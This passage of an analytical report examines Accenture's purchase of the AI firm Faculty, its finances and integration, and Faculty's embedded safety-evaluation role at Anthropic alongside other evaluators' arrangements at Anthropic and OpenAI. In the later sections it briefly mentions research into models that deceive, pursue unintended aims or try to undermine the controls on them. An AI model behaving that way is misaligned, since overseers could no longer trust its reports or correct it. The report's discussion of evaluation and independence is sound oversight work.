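In December 2025 Sweet announced that Accenture would stop reporting separate AI figures after these, because AI was now part of nearly everything the company did. That is a fair reason, and the decision followed a strong year in which AI bookings nearly doubled.

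Investors lost the only direct way to check the claim that AI brings in more work than it takes away. S&P Global reported that analysts had expected AI bookings of $9.3 billion for the year to August 2026, but nobody outside Accenture can now tell whether it reached that figure. As a partial substitute, Accenture offered figures on its work with AI and data suppliers, but a project that uses Snowflake's database software, for example, may involve no AI. From the 2027 financial year, Accenture will combine the figures for the newer suppliers with those for its ten largest partners and report them once a year, which will make them harder to interpret.

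### Faculty beside other purchases

Other technology services companies were also buying AI firms. The table compares the Faculty deal with two others by Accenture and four by its competitors. The buyers or sellers announced the prices, except for Faculty's, which comes from press reports. The multiples are approximate.

| Buyer | Target | Agreed | Staff | Price | Price as a multiple of annual revenue | What the buyer wanted |
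|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Faculty | January 2026 | 400 | About $1 billion | 18 | AI specialists, decision software, safety testing |
| Accenture | Dragos, runZero and NetRise | June 2026 | 703 | $4.2 billion | 20 | Security software for industrial machinery |
| Accenture | Ookla | March 2026 | 430 | $1.2 billion | 5 | Network data sold by subscription |
| Capgemini | WNS | July 2025 | About 65,000 | $3.3 billion | 2.5 | Outsourced office work to automate with AI agents |
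| Coforge | Encora | December 2025 | About 9,300 | $2.35 billion | 4 | AI-led software engineering |
| Tata Consultancy Services | Coastal Cloud | December 2025 | 400 | $700 million | 5 | Salesforce and AI consulting |
| Wipro | Harman's digital services unit | August 2025 | About 5,600 | $375 million | 1.2 | Engineering and AI services |

Faculty's revenue multiple is close to that of the Dragos group, which sells software, and far above those of the service companies. Coastal Cloud is the closest match to Faculty in size and type of work, but Tata paid less than a third as much per dollar of revenue for it as Accenture paid for Faculty.

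Faculty was unusual in being priced like a software company while still earning its money mostly like a consultancy. Its revenue per employee was about $150,000 in its last full accounts before the sale, compared with about $537,000 at Ookla and about $296,000 in recurring revenue alone at the Dragos group. Growth partly explains the pricing, since Faculty's revenue was rising by 29% a year and Ookla's by only 8%, but the Dragos group was growing faster than Faculty, at 53%.

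Capgemini made nearly the opposite bet when it bought WNS, which employs people to handle insurance claims, accounts and customer queries for other companies. AI agents may soon do this work. Capgemini paid about $50,000 per employee, while Accenture paid roughly $2.5 million per employee for Faculty. Capgemini will keep the savings if it can automate the work faster than clients cut the prices they pay, but otherwise it will have bought a large business in decline. Accenture already had plenty of this kind of outsourcing work, so it had less reason to buy more of it and a stronger reason to buy a firm whose staff could automate it.

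### Where the larger sums went

Just before its shares fell sharply, Accenture agreed to its biggest purchase of the year, which covered runZero, NetRise and part of Dragos. Dragos makes software that detects attacks on the control systems of power grids, factories and pipelines. runZero finds the devices on a network and their weaknesses, and NetRise inspects the software inside them. Accenture valued the three companies at about $4.175 billion in total, including the part of Dragos it did not buy.

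Fenwick, the law firm that represented Dragos, puts the company's valuation at $3.25 billion, which leaves about $925 million for runZero and NetRise. Accenture spent about $3 billion on all three. If it paid the full $925 million for those two, it spent around $2.1 billion on Dragos, enough to buy a little under two thirds of the company.

Dina's article describes this as growth that AI is less likely to automate away. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because AI also helps attackers, and a power company will not stop paying for protection when attacks become easier to launch. Dragos also sells a product that, unlike Frontier, many customers can use with little change.

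In December 2025 Accenture made a less visible deal about as large as Faculty's, agreeing to buy 65% of DLB Associates, an American firm that designs data centres, where AI systems run. Accenture's accounts for February show $476 million for shares in acquired companies that other owners still hold and may sell to it. If all of that relates to the remaining 35% of DLB, the whole firm was worth about $1.36 billion and Accenture's stake about $880 million.

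Accenture has continued to buy smaller firms for their data. In October 2026 it bought Sagacity, a British customer-data company with more than 140 employees (Tech.eu, *Accenture acquires UK customer intelligence firm Sagacity*, 2026). Data that nobody else holds is harder for a client to reproduce with a coding agent than a consultant's report.

### Buying, building or partnering

Buying Faculty was a poor bargain as a way to obtain labour alone. Accenture could have tried to build a similar team instead. If it had hired 400 specialists at a total cost of $300,000 each per year, it would have spent $120 million a year, so $1 billion would have paid for more than eight years of their work.

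Accenture could not easily hire a group that already knew how to work together and had government references and a record in safety testing. Recruiting 400 strong people might take two or three years, and the best candidates often choose an employer for its existing team. Models and tools change so fast that a team assembled in 2029 might face established competitors. The time saved is therefore a better argument for the purchase than the scarcity of skilled people, although the two are connected.

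A partnership is cheaper than an acquisition and easier to end. Accenture's ten largest partners, including the big cloud and software companies, are involved in more than 60% of its revenue. Accenture had also been Faculty's partner for two years. But its partners can also work with its competitors. OpenAI enlisted three other consultancies alongside Accenture to promote its agent platform, and Anthropic's safety partnership with Accenture is not exclusive. If Capgemini or Deloitte had bought Faculty, Accenture might have lost access to both Faculty's Frontier software and the people who knew how to install it.

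A consultancy can also take a small stake in a company or buy only part of it. Accenture's minority stakes in private companies rose in value from $721 million to $852 million in the six months to February 2026. It bought control of DLB and Dragos but left a share of each with other owners. Any founders who keep shares have a reason to stay and make the business grow, since growth would make their shares worth more. Dragos will continue as an independent business under its co-founder, Robert Lee. Accenture bought Faculty outright and put its founder in charge of technology for the whole group, which suits a buyer that wants to change itself more than one that wants to add a profitable subsidiary.

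### Palantir as partner and competitor

Accenture's dealings with Palantir show how hard it is to separate these choices. In the same half-year, Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, which Bloomberg called a rival to Palantir, and bought two other companies, RANGR Data in the United States and Decho in Britain, because they were good at installing Palantir's software. Decho concentrates on defence and the public sector, two of Faculty's main markets.

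Accenture's partnership with Palantir is older than either purchase. NHS England chose Palantir in November 2023 to build a national data platform, under a contract worth up to £330 million, and Accenture was one of the companies working with Palantir on it. Accenture now has a business group dedicated to Palantir, and its management told investors in October that it could supply more forward-deployed engineers than Palantir could alone.

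Accenture can therefore offer a British ministry either a system that Decho's staff build on Palantir's platform or a custom one that Faculty's staff build, perhaps with Frontier. Suppose the ministry has £10 million and a Palantir licence would cost £4 million of it. Accenture would earn £6 million from the first option and £10 million from the second, though with the second it would also have to pay to develop and maintain the software. On these hypothetical figures, Accenture has a reason to favour its own product, and that reason would grow as Frontier needed less custom work.

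Accenture also has reasons to protect its work with Palantir. Palantir's platform can bring Accenture clients that Frontier cannot, because it is well known and already installed in many organisations. Accenture's work with Palantir and its other newer partners is also growing fast, and it would be foolish to endanger that work for a product with one publicly named drug company as a customer.

For now, Accenture and Palantir probably gain more from working together than they lose by competing. The relationship will become more awkward if Accenture succeeds in its plan to earn more from software, because Palantir makes its money from software.

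### How earlier purchases turned out

A consultancy's main asset is its staff, who can leave after a sale. In *Predictable Exodus*, a study of American technology start-ups, the economist J. Daniel Kim found that 33% of employees who arrived through an acquisition left within a year, compared with 12% of similar people hired in the normal way. Kim attributes the difference to the fact that acquired staff, unlike ordinary recruits, did not choose their new employer. At those rates, a company of 400 would lose about 130 people in the first year instead of about 50. Faculty's staff may be especially likely to consider leaving, since many had chosen a small London firm over a large consultancy.

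Retention payments can delay departures, but people who stay only for the money may leave after the last payment. A count of remaining staff after one year can therefore make a purchase look more successful than it turns out to be.

Even staff who stay after an acquisition can have less time for the work that made their firm worth buying. A data scientist who used to spend four days a week on a model may spend two of them in sales meetings for a much larger company. Accenture could keep Faculty's staff together, which would preserve their habits but do little to change the rest of the group, or spread them across the company, where hundreds of thousands of other employees would vastly outnumber them.

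The most encouraging precedent is McKinsey's 2015 purchase of QuantumBlack, a small London analytics firm that had worked with Formula One teams. McKinsey kept the name, recruited around the original team and eventually called its whole AI business QuantumBlack. Accenture seems to hope to build on Faculty in the same way.

Accenture has also promoted the founder of an acquired company before. It bought the advertising agency Droga5 in 2019, and two years later put the agency's founder, David Droga, in charge of its entire marketing business. That business grew from about $12.5 billion of revenue in the 2021 financial year to $19 billion in 2024, a rise of 52%, while the whole of Accenture grew by 28%. Further acquisitions contributed to the marketing business's growth, so Droga can't take credit for all of it. He stayed in the job for four years, longer than many founders stay after a sale.

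Element AI, a Montreal company, built custom AI systems for clients, as Faculty does. The software company ServiceNow bought it in 2020 for a reported $230 million and wound down its customer contracts, because it wanted the staff to work on its own products. Accenture has less reason to do that, since serving clients is its business. The case is still relevant to organisations that depend on a small supplier, as several British government departments do on Faculty, because a new owner may end their contracts.

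Some of Accenture's own acquisitions have failed. According to Lichtenberg, its 2025 restructuring charges covered the disposal of two companies it had bought earlier. That is a small number for a company that had bought 69 in two years, but it is not a full count of disappointing acquisitions, because a company that loses its best people and is absorbed into a larger department is not recorded as a disposal.

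Accenture prefers to cite its cybersecurity business, which it built through many acquisitions and its own hiring. Revenue there rose from $700 million in 2016 to $10 billion in 2025, an average of about 35% a year. This growth shows that Accenture can absorb specialist firms and keep selling their skills over a long period, but it does not measure the return on the acquisitions, because it combines revenue that came with the acquired firms and sales that Accenture won afterwards.

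Acquisitions are also becoming a larger part of Accenture's growth. In the autumn of 2025 its revenue grew by 5% at constant exchange rates, and nearly four percentage points of that came from the existing business. For the year to August 2027 it forecasts growth of 3% to 6%, with acquisitions supplying 2 to 2.5 points. At the midpoints, acquisitions would supply half the growth. A purchase like Faculty then has to add its own sales and also help Accenture's other 814,000 people win work they would otherwise have lost. Accenture has published no figure that would show whether it does.

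## March to December 2026: Faculty inside Accenture

Accenture has kept Faculty together since completing the purchase on 16 March 2026, and in June it began moving other specialists into the company. On 9 June, Faculty (2026) announced that Halfspace, a Danish AI developer that Accenture had bought in March 2025, was joining it with about 100 staff. Faculty described both firms as "wholly owned by Accenture", which usually means they are subsidiaries with their own accounts and contracts. Faculty still uses its own name. In September, Anthropic called it "Accenture's specialist AI business" when choosing it to lead the new safety partnership.

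### A larger Faculty

The transfer suggests that Accenture wants to gather AI specialists around Faculty, much as McKinsey did with QuantumBlack, instead of spreading Faculty's 400 people across the group. It also makes Faculty's growth harder to measure, because it made Faculty about 25% larger without any recruitment or new customers and added nothing to Accenture's overall size. Accenture had already owned Halfspace for more than a year when Faculty called the move the first step of its global expansion.

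All three founders were still at Faculty in June, three months after the sale. Warner was chief executive, Angie Ma spoke for the company that month when it announced its Australian office, and Andy Brookes spoke as its chief technology officer when it released the Life Sciences Developer Studio. Claus Bek Nielsen, a founding partner of Halfspace, was still running that firm 15 months after Accenture bought it. His case is slightly more encouraging because he had stayed beyond the first year, when a third of the acquired employees in J. Daniel Kim's study left.

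Founders often have money that depends on staying, so they are a poor guide to whether other staff will stay. Companies rarely announce an engineer's resignation. Faculty's accounts for the year to March 2026 will not help much either, because they cover only 16 days under Accenture. They are due at Companies House by the end of December. Unless Faculty changes its accounting year, its first accounts for a full year under Accenture will not be due until the end of 2027.

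It is less clear who runs Faculty from day to day. Warner has the title, but he also has a job at Accenture, which is about 2,000 times Faculty's size, so somebody else probably makes many of the decisions he used to make. Faculty's June announcements do not name a deputy.

### The fellowship in India and Australia

In January Accenture said it planned to expand the fellowship, as eWeek reported. Faculty has since set out plans for courses in two countries.

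In a job advertisement, Faculty invited applications for a pilot course in Bengaluru, India, which it hoped to start in early September 2026. The format is the same as in Britain, but Accenture hires the fellows for the eight weeks. They work alongside Accenture's teams, so the course is also a trial period for possible recruits. Faculty does not guarantee them a permanent job. The advertisement is evidence that Faculty planned the course, but it does not confirm that the course took place.

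The plan for Australia is larger. On 24 June, Faculty (2026) announced an office there led by Rohan Silva, an entrepreneur who once advised the British prime minister David Cameron. The fellowship's first partners are the government of Western Australia, the local chemicals and fertiliser company WesCEF, and Accenture. According to Edith Cowan University's *Faculty Fellowship launches at ECU*, 25 fellows will start in January 2027 and the programme should run for three years. Faculty also plans later courses in Brisbane, Melbourne and Sydney.

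Faculty has trained more than 500 fellows in 12 years, or about 42 a year, so a group of 25 is a substantial addition. The course is also open to undergraduates, although the founders designed it for people with science doctorates. Two weeks of teaching is less likely to be enough for someone who has never done research.

Paul Papalia, Western Australia's defence industry minister, said the fellowship would strengthen "sovereign capability", which usually means being able to do something without foreign help. The term is an odd description of a course run by a British subsidiary of a Dublin-based company, and only 12 of the 25 places require a degree from a Western Australian university. Still, training is one of the better things to buy from a foreign supplier, because the trainees can stay if the supplier leaves.

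The January promise has led to detailed plans with named partners. The first Australian fellows cannot finish before late February 2027, so it is too early to judge the results there.

### What the technology chief controls

*Marc Warner*, his profile on Accenture's website, lists both his posts but doesn't mention a budget, staff numbers or any power to choose suppliers. Accenture has separate units for "AI and Data" and "Technology", but its fact sheet does not put either under Warner. The fact sheet's short list of senior leaders contains only the chief financial officer, the chief operating officer and Sweet. Warner may therefore have a great deal of influence but little direct control. A headline from the Danish business newspaper Børsen, listed in Faculty's *Newsroom*, wrongly called him the boss of 786,000 employees, a job Sweet holds.

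This also makes Warner's performance hard to judge, because outsiders will probably never know whether he has persuaded Accenture to choose better tools or drop a poor supplier. By contrast, David Droga, the last founder of an acquired company to rise this far at Accenture, ran a marketing business with its own published revenue.

The profile also mentions Warner's membership of the British government's Digital Economy Advisory Group but gives no dates. If he is still a member, he is advising a government that buys from both of his employers.

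### "Politics projects"

Warner told an online Fortune event in October that the number of important processes large organisations had "really, truly reinvented" around AI was "basically close to zero" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Close to zero'*). He said most companies use AI for peripheral work such as marketing and meeting notes, although coding is perhaps an exception because they can measure the returns. He compared them to early factories that used electricity only for lighting, before owners redesigned production around electric motors.

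Greg Ulrich of Mastercard explained on the same panel why peripheral uses achieve so little. If a company speeds up one step in an 80-step process, work piles up at the next one. If each step takes a day, making one instant cuts the total from 80 days to 79, and the company may not save even that day if the next team can't work any faster. It has to change the whole process, which is also the argument for simulating a whole process in Frontier.

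Warner called such changes "politics projects" and said that until recently he had thought of them as technology projects. He is probably right about the politics, because an insurer that rebuilds its claims process also decides which managers lose staff and budget, and those managers can obstruct the work. But the argument suits Accenture, which sponsored the event and sells advice on reorganising companies. If the main obstacle were technical, a client might do better to hire engineers from OpenAI or Anthropic.

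The remark is also awkward for Accenture because, by Warner's standard, nearly all the advanced AI work it has sold must be either peripheral or unfinished. The company has sold billions of dollars' worth of this work, and Fairfield reported that about 100 more clients began their first such work in the three months to August 2026. When the sale closed in March, Accenture said that Faculty would help it reinvent clients' "core and critical business processes", but seven months later its technology chief could see hardly any examples of this anywhere.

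Seven months is a short time to change how a bank or a ministry works, so this is not evidence that the purchase has failed, but the most important promise to clients has no visible result yet. That conclusion also depends heavily on how strictly one reads "truly". Ulrich considered Mastercard very advanced in redesigning its product development, with smaller teams and faster results, and that would probably count under a looser standard.

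The audience also asked Warner who is responsible when an AI agent goes wrong. He answered that in general the business owner is accountable for its value, the technologist for whether it works and the chief information security officer for its security. He advised most companies not to worry much about blame yet, except after a critical incident such as a major security breach. This seems reasonable, because people who expect punishment for a failed experiment will stop experimenting. But all three people he listed would normally work for the client. He left out the supplier that built the agent, which would often be Accenture, and a client would be wise to settle the supplier's responsibility in the contract.

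Based on Accenture's calculations, Warner expects AI to keep advancing at its current pace until nearly 2030. He thinks energy shortages could begin to slow it in the West in the early 2030s. If he is right, a process that a company redesigns around today's models may need redesigning again before the project has paid for itself. Ulrich said consulting tools that Mastercard had built only about a year earlier were already "quaint".

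### Government contracts under a new owner

When a company's shares are sold, its contracts normally stay with it. A department that hired Faculty before the sale still has a contract with Faculty, and nobody has to publish a notice transferring the work to Accenture. Many government contracts let the department withdraw after a change of ownership, but a satisfied department does not need to do anything. A lack of transfer notices would therefore not show how the sale had affected the work.

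The public register is likely to understate Faculty's government work from now on. New awards can take months to appear. The notice for Faculty's £930,000 NHSX contract came out 286 days after the award. With the same delay, a contract signed on the day the sale closed would become public on 27 December 2026. Faculty's staff can also work on contracts in Accenture's name, and those notices may never mention Faculty.

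The education department's £6 million Content Store contract was due to end on 1 September 2026, less than six months after the sale. A follow-on award would be a good test of whether Faculty can keep its public clients under a new owner. Faculty has lost a small advantage in competing for such contracts, because departments can no longer count money paid to it towards their targets for spending with smaller firms. The education department had classed Faculty as a small or medium-sized enterprise, but the usual definition also counts a parent company's staff.

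### Too small to see in the results

The first quarter that included Faculty, from March to May 2026, was disappointing for Accenture. According to Jain and Khandelwal, new bookings fell by 1.9% to $19.3 billion. Consulting bookings rose by 13%, but managed-services bookings fell by 15% to $9.1 billion after clients postponed several large contracts. Management said the problem was timing, and managed-services bookings reached a record $12.8 billion the next quarter, which supports that explanation. Managed-services bookings averaged about $11 billion over the two quarters, slightly more than the $10.7 billion in spring 2025.

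Accenture also beat its June forecasts. Revenue in the last quarter was $18.7 billion, above the forecast range of $17.75 billion to $18.4 billion, and revenue for the year grew 5% at constant exchange rates, above the forecast 3% to 4%.

Jain and Khandelwal put AI bookings for the spring quarter at $2.3 billion, up 53% from a year earlier, although Accenture had said in December that it would stop reporting them. It is unclear whether the figure came from Accenture. If the figure is correct, AI made up about 12% of new bookings, compared with 10.5% in the autumn.

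Faculty could not have noticeably affected any of these totals. The table shows estimates of the revenue it added between 16 March and 31 August, at $1.35 to the pound. The middle row assumes that Faculty's 29% growth continued for two more years after its March 2025 accounts, and the last row doubles that estimate.

| Faculty's annual revenue | Added to Accenture's year | Share of Accenture's $74.2 billion |
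|---|---|---|
| £41.7 million (no growth since March 2025) | $26 million | 0.04% |
| £69 million (29% growth for two years) | $43 million | 0.06% |
| £139 million (twice that) | $87 million | 0.12% |

Accenture rounds its annual revenue to the nearest $100 million, so the first two amounts are smaller than the largest possible rounding error of $50 million. Accenture takes in about $203 million of revenue a day, or $26 million in roughly three hours. To add one percentage point to the group's growth, Faculty would need about $740 million of extra sales, 13 times its revenue in the year to March 2025.

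The regional and industry figures are no more useful. Health and public service, which includes much of Faculty's traditional market, was Accenture's slowest-growing industry group, at 2%. But the group's revenue is $15.2 billion, and Accenture faced weak demand from the American federal government. Even if Faculty had doubled its public-sector work, the group's growth rate would still have been about 2%.

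The purchase is even harder to judge from Accenture's share price. By 19 September the shares had fallen more than 25% in what Insider Monkey's *Can Accenture (ACN) Turn Its AI Strategy Into Sustainable Growth?* called a rough year for investors. They rose sharply after the October results, but The Irish Times' *Will Dublin-headquartered Accenture survive or thrive in the age of AI?* (2026) still described that month's investor day as an attempt to calm jitters. The rise on 1 October alone added about $18 billion to Accenture's market value, roughly 18 times the headline price of Faculty.

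## Faculty's safety testing under Accenture's ownership

The public record of Faculty's safety work since the sale is short. In June it published the results of ARES, its system for drawing out dangerous answers in long conversations, and in September Anthropic chose it to lead a team of evaluators inside the company. This record is probably incomplete, because tests for governments and developers often become public months later, or only through a brief acknowledgement in a system card. An undated advertisement on startup.jobs is for a safety team associate with client experience and perhaps red-teaming experience, but does not show whether the team has grown.

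### A wider job at Anthropic

The new job involves much more than writing biology tasks for Anthropic to run. As Anthropic describes it, embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the staff who make them. Faculty's team is to red-team models, test their safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, which look for signs that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic also wants embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, so Faculty may have to report that its client broke one, which is more awkward than reporting a high test score.

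Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, quotes Anthropic's reason for choosing Accenture, its knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice. This knowledge is useful because someone who has installed an AI agent in an insurer's claims department knows which permissions it really gets and can test what it does with them. But Accenture has this knowledge because it sells such installations, many of them built on Claude.

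Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) gets its total by adding the two companies' planned investments of at least $1 billion each over five years. The actual total could be smaller if Accenture funds part of its share from Anthropic's fees. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, which is 0.3% of Accenture's revenue but more than twice Faculty's, if Faculty's sales have kept growing at 29% and reached about $93 million. Some of the money will presumably go to computing and Anthropic's own staff, but if half reached Faculty, Anthropic would be paying it more than all its other clients combined.

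### What Accenture has at stake

Accenture had close ties to Anthropic before it bought Faculty. In December 2025, a month before Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Bloomberg reported that in March 2026, three days after the purchase closed, Accenture told investors it expected its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and similar partners to more than double.

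If Faculty's team found a fault serious enough to delay a new Claude model by three months, Accenture's consultants would have to postpone projects that depended on the model, and its programmers would wait longer for a better tool. Before the sale, such a delay would have harmed Faculty very little.

Accenture's other interests weigh against overly mild findings from Faculty. Accenture also installs OpenAI's models, so it could make up some of the lost work if clients left Anthropic. It is also building a safety business, and clients who worry about safety are more likely to buy its services. Accenture's interests are therefore not enough to predict whether Faculty's findings would be too mild or too harsh.

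The work with OpenAI creates a separate confidentiality problem. Faculty's evaluators may learn what an unreleased Claude model can do while their colleagues advise a bank on whether to buy from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### How an interest could change a result

An evaluator can produce a reassuring report without falsifying anything, because much of the work is judgement. One with an interest in the result can most easily influence it through the choice of tests. Suppose a model could behave badly in 20 areas, it has faults in two of them, and a team has time to examine five. A team that picks its five at random will miss both faults 55% of the time (15/20 × 14/19), so an outsider who sees one clean report cannot tell whether the team chose at random or deliberately avoided the faulty areas.

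The wording of results leaves almost as much room to favour the client. The uplift trial of Claude Opus 4 had a wide margin of error, so a report could accurately say either "the result was below the limit" or "the result could not rule out a breach", though the first would have pleased the client more.

Someone then has to decide what to publish and when. A developer can ask the evaluator to remove a paragraph because it contains a trade secret, and the evaluator must decide whether to argue. The evaluator may worry about losing the next contract even if the developer makes no threat. At Accenture, a colleague in another department with a sales target may manage that contract.

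This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence of bias. No public evidence has emerged that Faculty softened a finding for Anthropic, OpenAI or anyone else, before or after the sale. Bias would have to show up in the results. It would be reasonable to suspect bias if Faculty's conclusions were repeatedly milder than another evaluator's on the same questions about the same models, but that comparison is possible only if both can publish.

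### The case for Accenture

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that developers paid their testers long before Accenture bought Faculty. Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the clients whose models Faculty checked before release. A small company can be more afraid of losing such a client than a large one. Accenture could lose the whole Anthropic evaluation contract with little effect on its finances, whereas an independent Faculty with £12 million in the bank would have had more reason to worry.

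This answers the worry about fees well, but it doesn't address Accenture's sales of Claude to other companies, which are new to Faculty and probably worth more than the testing. Accenture's size also doesn't necessarily protect the people who do the tests. If most of Faculty's income comes to depend on Anthropic, losing the contract will matter to Faculty's managers even if it doesn't matter to Accenture's shareholders.

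The better argument for Accenture's ownership is that it could give Faculty more capacity for testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has six people inside Anthropic. If a quarter of Anthropic's $200 million a year went on specialists at $300,000 each, it would pay for about 165. Accenture can also afford secure buildings and equipment, which matter when evaluators handle unreleased models that thieves and foreign governments would want. A larger team can examine more than five areas out of 20, and the added coverage could outweigh a modest loss of independence.

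According to Stanciuc, Anthropic thinks evaluators should be paid from a pooled fund or by governments, and is paying them directly because neither arrangement exists yet. With a pooled fund, several developers would contribute and somebody else would choose the evaluator, so the evaluator would risk much less by annoying one of them. Faculty worked under a small version of this arrangement when the AI Safety Fund paid for ARES, although the tests covered two Chinese models rather than those of the fund's best-known backers.

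### The rule for auditors

Financial auditors face the same difficulty, since the companies they examine pay them. Accenture began as the consulting arm of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and separated from it in 2000. Arthur Andersen kept a consulting business of its own, and that year it earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and Arthur Andersen soon followed.

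Lawmakers let companies keep paying their auditors but restricted what else the auditors could sell them. America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stops an auditor from keeping a listed client's books, designing its financial computer systems or running its internal audit. In 2014 the European Union banned a similar list of services for listed companies, banks and insurers, and capped fees for most other non-audit work at 70% of the average audit fee. Britain has comparable rules.

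Accenture mostly sells Claude alongside Anthropic instead of selling advice to it, so these bans do not quite fit. A closer precedent is Ernst & Young, which audited PeopleSoft while its consultants earned large fees installing PeopleSoft's software for other businesses. In 2004 a judge at the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking on new publicly listed audit clients for six months. Accenture's position with Anthropic is much the same, but no regulator has made a rule against it.

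Auditors also work to detailed published standards, and regulators inspect their files. AI evaluators do not yet have such standards or inspections. This makes a commercial conflict more worrying, because outsiders have no standard method to compare an evaluator's choices against.

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 people signed a letter asking for a rule similar to the one for auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies and should not have "other significant commercial business with them". On any ordinary reading, Accenture does not meet the second condition. The signatories also wanted each developer to use several evaluators. In the example with 20 areas, three teams choosing independently and at random would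 all miss both faults 17% of the time, compared with 55% for one team.

The Forum's twelve members, all research organisations, also have interests of their own, and some do the same work as Faculty. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the money and staff that link many of them to the AI industry and to charities funded by people who made fortunes in it. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), finds gaps in the Forum's own independence standard, AEF-1. For example, the standard's employment check misses past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard can do little about an evaluator who writes a favourable report in the hope of being invited back. These are fair criticisms, and the last applies to every evaluator that needs a developer's permission for access. But an evaluator that also sells the developer's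 product has a stronger incentive to be lenient than one that only hopes to be invited back.

### METR at Anthropic

In October Anthropic set out a stricter arrangement with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) promises METR's team access like an employee's and lets METR publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto the reports. Anthropic can, however, require some redactions. It also supplied equipment and desks, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

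METR published a report on 5 November that showed how much the power to redact can matter. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

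Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked why information had been redacted. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and declines to give the committee the full text. The reason is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a laboratory speeds up its research. Still, an unpaid evaluator with unusual access produced an important finding that outsiders have to take largely on trust. METR could at least tell readers how much was redacted.

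### OpenAI's four assessors

Negotiations over such terms had been going on in private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets.

Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access to OpenAI. The pilot OpenAI announced in November is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Its protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

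Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has published the clearest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what access it requested and what it received. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above OpenAI's managers.

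Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the limits on its work as essential. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a term under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far for a firm conclusion. Without the right to describe the limits on its work, Apollo might have had to publish a weak result with no explanation.

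Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, is the closest of the four to Faculty's earlier role as a supplier. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

| Evaluator | Payment | Access | Right to publish | Developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
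| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic funds the work | Like an employee's, as planned in September | Apparently narrower than METR's | Unclear |
| METR at Anthropic | None for the November report | Like an employee's | Yes, with no veto | Can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed scope, four months | Two reports | Can redact confidential evidence; must confirm staff interviews |
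| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Yes | Can redact and ask for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None, but OpenAI covers computing | Selected models and tests, six weeks | Released models only | Can request redactions; approves staff and access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The inner workings of models | Some findings | Can redact and ask for delay |

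### What protects Faculty's findings

Much less is public about Faculty's terms than about Transluce's or Apollo's. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it said that many details were still being worked out and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators could see or how they should report. In October it said that its other evaluators, including Accenture, had less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Faculty's current terms may therefore fall short of the September plan.

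Anthropic has published a general test of independence, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole easily passes the financial part, but the operational part is harder because thousands of its programmers use Claude Code. Faculty alone could fail the financial part within a year or two if the contract grows as planned.

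European law would not settle the matter. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. The Act bars bodies that certify certain high-risk systems, such as some used for biometric identification, from selling consultancy that could compromise their judgement. That rule does not cover Faculty's work on Claude. Britain has detailed rules for auditors but has mostly relied on voluntary agreements for frontier testing. Byrne's committee could ask Anthropic about its redactions, but it received an explanation, not the evidence.

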